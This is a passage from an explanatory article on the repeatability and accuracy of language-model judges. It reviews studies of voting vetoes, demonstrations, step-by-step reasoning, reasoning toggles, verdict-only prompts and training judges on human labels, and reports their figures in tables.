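The veto is better at estimating a system's overall quality than at judging individual items. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would catch about 23 of them and miss 52. It would also reject about 42 valid pieces, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong. The estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, because the missed items and wrong rejections largely cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge at finding invalid feedback, would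 catch 40 of the 75 but wrongly reject about 150 valid pieces.

Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold for this task and these judges. A four-vote veto would make a panel of strict judges even stricter. The researchers also estimated each judge's error rates and corrected the totals for them. Using labelled feedback from five systems, this cut the largest error to 1.2 points. The correction relies on each judge making errors at the same rates whichever system it evaluates, and it changes only the totals, not the individual verdicts.

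## What demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning change

Unlike temperature zero and voting, some remedies change the judge's prompt. Some evaluators add demonstrations, which are labelled examples of how to decide (few-shot prompting). Others tell the judge to reason step by step before it gives a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting). Researchers developed both methods to help models solve problems and later applied them to judging. Either method can make a judge's verdicts agree more with human opinion without making them more repeatable.

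### Moving the cut-off and steadying it

For a judge of summaries, a demonstration is an article, a summary and the correct label. The prompt includes several of these before the item to be judged. They can settle what a written definition leaves open, such as which missing points count as key in the SummaC template. If one summary is labelled "consistent" although it omits a minor detail, and the next is labelled "inconsistent" because it omits the main event, the pair narrows the range in which the cut-off can lie. Examples near the boundary narrow it most. In the cut-off example, a judge shown that a 10 passes and a 1 fails still has little to go on when a summary scores 6.

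Suppose people pass summaries that score at least 7, while the judge's cut-off is 6. Demonstrations might move the judge's cut-off to 7. If the cut-off also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 1, demonstrations might keep it constant. The table gives the calculated results for summaries whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, when the judge's impression varies between runs as before.

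| Judge's cut-off | One run agrees with people | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Varies around 6 | 88% | 87% |
| Varies around 7 | 91% | 87% |
| Always 6 | 90% | 94% |
| Always 7 | 96% | 94% |

Moving the cut-off from 6 to 7 improves the judge's agreement with people but doesn't change its agreement with itself, because as many summaries score near 7 as near 6. Keeping the cut-off constant across runs improves both kinds of agreement. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether demonstrations made the verdicts less random.

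### Stating the evidence first

Step-by-step reasoning changes the judge's impression of the text. In the SummaC item about the white whale Migaloo, a judge that reasons can list the summary's claims (a whale from the Australian coast, a capture, the Western Isles) and look for each one in the article. If the judge overlooks the invented capture in half its runs when it answers directly, but in only one run in ten when it reasons, the chance that two runs disagree falls from 50% to 18%.

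Reasoning can also make verdicts less repeatable, both because two runs may check different things and because a more accurate judge can agree with itself less often. A judge that never notices the capture calls the summary consistent every time, which is wrong. If reasoning lets it notice the capture in half its runs, its accuracy on this item rises from 0% to 50%, while the agreement between two runs falls from 100% to 50%.

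### Ten demonstrations on SummaC

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested both methods on SummaC with their three judges. They added five positive and five negative examples to the prompt, told the judge to think step by step before answering, or did both. The table gives alpha over three runs, and the balanced accuracy of a majority vote of those runs, in percent.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B: alpha | Accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled): alpha | Accuracy | Qwen3 32B: alpha | Accuracy |
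|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.326 | 61.4 | 0.628 | 72.3 | 0.788 | 80.6 |
| Demonstrations | 0.325 | 62.9 | 0.617 | 72.8 | 0.780 | 80.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.322 | 60.8 | 0.613 | 71.6 | 0.780 | 80.4 |
| Both | 0.321 | 60.1 | 0.613 | 72.1 | 0.780 | 80.3 |

Neither method made any judge noticeably more repeatable. Alpha fell in all nine comparisons, but this is weak evidence of harm. Chance could shift each alpha by about 0.01, or more if the verdicts were lopsided, and the largest fall was 0.015. The three comparisons for each judge also share one baseline, so if that baseline was high by chance, all three would look like falls. The evidence against a large benefit is stronger, because with more than 5,000 summaries the test would probably have detected a rise in alpha of 0.05. Even that rise would have left Llama far below 0.8.

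Accuracy changed just as little. Demonstrations raised Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points, but a gain of this size between two votes could easily be chance, because the accuracy of its single runs had a standard deviation of 2.06 points. If the gain is real, it would fit a cut-off that moved without becoming steadier. Reasoning alone lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.6 points, and adding both methods lowered it by 1.3, although demonstrations alone had raised it.

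Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that the methods did little because DeepSeek and Qwen are reasoning models. Such models already reason before they answer, so an instruction to think step by step adds little, and earlier work had found that demonstrations don't always help them. This explanation is plausible for those two judges, but it can't explain the result for Llama, which is not a reasoning model and had the most room to improve.

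Llama may have written little reasoning despite the instruction to do so. The default template specifies a single number as output, and if that line stayed in the prompt, it conflicted with the instruction to reason. Alternatively, the benefits of reasoning on some summaries may have cancelled the extra variation on others. SummaC merges six datasets labelled by different research teams, so the ten demonstrations may have been too few to convey a cut-off that fits all six.

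Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that different prompting strategies can't easily fix poor self-agreement. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers three open models, one task and one way of choosing demonstrations. Borderline examples, or examples chosen for their similarity to each new summary, might do more to make the judge's cut-off between yes and no consistent.

### Switching reasoning on in newer judges

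Many recent models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison than adding a sentence to the prompt. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) used this setting on judges that checked whether a response met each constraint in a set of instructions. In one example, the instructions call for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response has two sentences but contains the letter. Reasoning should help with such constraints, because the judge can go through the words one at a time.

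The benchmark has 653 constraints, which humans labeled "yes", "partial" or "no". Lee, Koh and colleagues ran each judge once at temperature 0 to measure accuracy and five times at temperature 1 to measure self-agreement. They tested four commercial models with and without reasoning.

| Judge | Macro-F1 without reasoning | With reasoning | Not unanimous in five runs without reasoning | With reasoning |
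|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.4% | 14.8% |

Macro-F1 scores each label by combining the share of its true cases that the judge found with the share of the judge's verdicts for that label that were right, then averages the three scores equally. It is more useful here than accuracy because people labelled 85% of the constraints "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than GPT-5.2, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.31.

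Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges but made three of them much less repeatable. For Haiku, the number of constraints with mixed verdicts rose from about 19 to about 92. Sonnet's self-agreement was essentially unchanged, improving by only about three constraints. The gains in macro-F1 are less certain than the losses in self-agreement because they rest partly on 33 constraints labelled "partial", though all four judges improved.

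Reasoning would produce this pattern if it helped a judge notice failures in some runs that it would otherwise always miss. Lee, Koh and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning changes how judges resolve borderline constraints and introduces variation in the process. Gerek and colleagues also found that reasoning made GPT-5.4 less repeatable in a test on code patches. Some of the mixed verdicts in *MCJudgeBench* are switches between "partial" and a neighbouring label, so the rates would be lower with only two labels.

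Reasoning did not consistently make judges less sensitive to changes in wording or layout either. Lee, Koh and colleagues reordered the constraints, changed their formatting or moved sections of the prompt, all at temperature zero. With reasoning on, the share of changed verdicts fell slightly for GPT-5.2 (from 9.0% to 8.6%) and Sonnet (from 6.4% to 6.2%) but rose for Haiku (from 5.7% to 7.2%) and Flash-Lite (from 5.6% to 6.7%). When they paraphrased or rearranged the response instead, turning reasoning on nearly doubled Flash-Lite's rate, from 3.8% to 7.4%.

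### Removing the explanation

The standard prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the judge explain its assessment before it chooses between two answers or calls a tie. To test the effect of removing that explanation, the researchers told 13 judges to give only the verdict.

The test has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as inconsistent if swapping the order changed the verdict. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were close in quality. The table gives the share of inconsistent pairs for some of the judges and the average over all 13.

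| Judge | Easy pairs, with explanation | Verdict only | Hard pairs, with explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
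| Average of 13 judges | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent when they gave no explanation. On hard pairs, only seven did, and the other six became more consistent, some only slightly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to capability, saying that weaker models depend on the explanation while the best ones can do without it. The figures only partly support that. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet it improved by 8.5 points when it stopped explaining. The shorter prompt may also have removed very little reasoning from a strong model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons internally before it writes anything.

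These results are better evidence about position bias than about random variation. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the hard pairs at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, its rate of inconsistent pairs stayed at about 38%. Random variation would have fallen at the lower temperatures, so most of that judge's inconsistency must have come from the order of the answers, which isn't a factor in a yes-or-no verdict on one text.

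In another experiment in the same paper, the judge first wrote a rubric for each question and then applied it to all the pairs of answers to that question, which reduced the rate of inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call "situational preference". A binary judge could likewise write its criteria once and apply them to every text. This might keep its reasoning from adding variation each time and help it agree with itself, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that different judges would need the same rubric to agree with one another.

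Greater reasoning effort also helped somewhat. Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model with three levels of reasoning, and found what they describe as a minor gain in the consistency of its verdicts from the lowest level to the highest.

For small models, reasoning seems to help more than demonstrations do. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with and without their reasoning mode. The non-reasoning judges generally did worse, even with aids such as demonstrations, rubrics and reference answers. The reasoning judges were also about 6% more consistent on average in tests of bias, such as position bias and the tendency to follow a stated majority opinion.

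This is compatible with the results from *MCJudgeBench*. A judge that checks the evidence may be harder to distract with an irrelevant cue, but its verdicts may still vary more across repeated runs of the same prompt.

### Nine strategies and four judges

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of prompting strategies, collecting 1,068,528 scores from four open-weight judges across 27 languages. Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 5. The nine strategies included a plain prompt, demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency voting, an expert role for the judge, and instructions in the language of the text.

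The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in the scores, and strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between them explained 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended heavily on the judge. For instance, compared with the plain prompt, instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 but lowered Aya's by 0.32.

Gemma's behaviour under the plain prompt probably explains much of that interaction. With that prompt, it scored answers to questions only 2.29 on average, though most were correct reference answers and the overall average for this task was above 4.5. Under the other strategies, its scores were in the same range as those of the other judges. The increase of 0.83 may therefore mostly reflect how poorly the plain prompt suited Gemma. The result still supports Mehrabi and colleagues' advice to test a strategy on the judge that will use it.

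Their demonstrations were one perfect example with a score of 5 and one completely wrong example with a score of 1. These illustrate the ends of the scale but don't show how to choose between neighbouring scores. The next table shows how much each judge's average score varied between languages in translation and summarization, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Lower values mean more similar scores across languages.

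| Judge | Plain prompt | With two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.173 | 0.181 |
| Average | 0.135 | 0.133 |

Demonstrations made the scores slightly more even for two judges and slightly less even for the other two, so the average hardly changed.

On summaries, scores varied least between languages with step-by-step reasoning, but the margin was small. The figure was 0.021 with reasoning, 0.025 with demonstrations and 0.031 with the plain prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that reasoning reduces variation by making the intermediate steps explicit. Its overall average of 0.036 seems far better than those of the other strategies, but it wasn't used for translation, where scores varied most between languages under every other strategy. Some of the variation in translation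 was also legitimate, because one of the datasets contained machine translations whose quality differed between languages.

Reasoning changed how strict the judges were. When they scored how well a summary covered the main ideas, their averages ranged from 3.48 to 3.80 with the plain prompt, depending on how much training text the languages had, and from 2.99 to 3.07 with reasoning. Yet of all the strategies, reasoning also produced the highest overall scores for summaries. Adding reasoning to the prompt could therefore change the pass rate if an evaluator used a fixed cut-off to turn these scores into pass-or-fail verdicts.

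Mehrabi and colleagues tested self-consistency voting by sampling three step-by-step evaluations at temperature 0.7 and keeping the most common score, or the average if all three differed. They used it only for questions and mathematics, and the published comparison averages the four judges. On questions, the gap between scores for English and for languages with little training text was 0.083 with voting and 0.081 with a single reasoned evaluation. On mathematics, the gap was 0.096 with voting and 0.542 without it. There were only eight mathematics problems per language, so a few unusual scores could have produced the large difference there.

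The study has limited relevance to yes-or-no verdicts. It used a five-level scale, and most of the texts were human-written references that deserved high marks, so scores could not differ much between strategies. Every strategy except voting ran at temperature zero, so the results show how scores vary between judges, prompts and languages, but not how often a judge contradicts itself on an identical prompt.

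### Training a judge on human labels

Demonstrations give a judge a handful of human decisions to read each time it runs, whereas training uses thousands of them to change the model itself. Ai and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model in their advertising study with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred outputs and less likely to produce rejected ones. No conversation appeared in both the training and the test data.

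| Judge | Ads with a "sponsored" label | Ads without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of eight frontier judges, untrained | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Before training, the small model did worse than all eight frontier judges. Even after training, it disagreed with the human label on nearly half the comparisons. Random guessing among the three options would disagree on two-thirds.

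Training seems to have corrected a systematic error about where advertisements should go. For advertisements without a label, people most often preferred a placement late in the answer, but seven of the eight frontier judges favoured the very end, as they did for labelled advertisements. A model can learn from examples that people don't share the judges' preference for the very end.

The task made this kind of learning unusually easy. The advertisement could appear in only four positions, which make six pairs, and people answered six questions about each pair, both with and without a label. The same 72 combinations recur in all 258 conversations, so a model could do well by learning the usual human answer to each combination, without getting better at reading a particular text. The frontier judges also received no demonstrations, so the comparison can't show whether a few human decisions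 in the prompt would have produced some of the same gain.

Higher accuracy does not show that a trained judge contradicts itself less. Feng and colleagues provide some evidence on consistency by running six judges that other researchers had trained, along with the models those judges started from. The table gives the share of hard pairs on which the verdict was inconsistent after a swap.

| Trained judge | Original model | Before training | After training |
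|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six judges became more consistent after training, and most improved much more than they did with any prompt change on SummaC. JudgeLRM-3B got worse on hard pairs, which Feng and colleagues attribute to biases in its training data that a small model may learn too closely. As before, the test does not separate position bias from random variation, so training may have mainly reduced the bias.

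A newer model can make such training unnecessary. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model not specifically trained to judge, was inconsistent on 38.8% of the same pairs, a lower rate than any of the six trained judges, four of which are larger.
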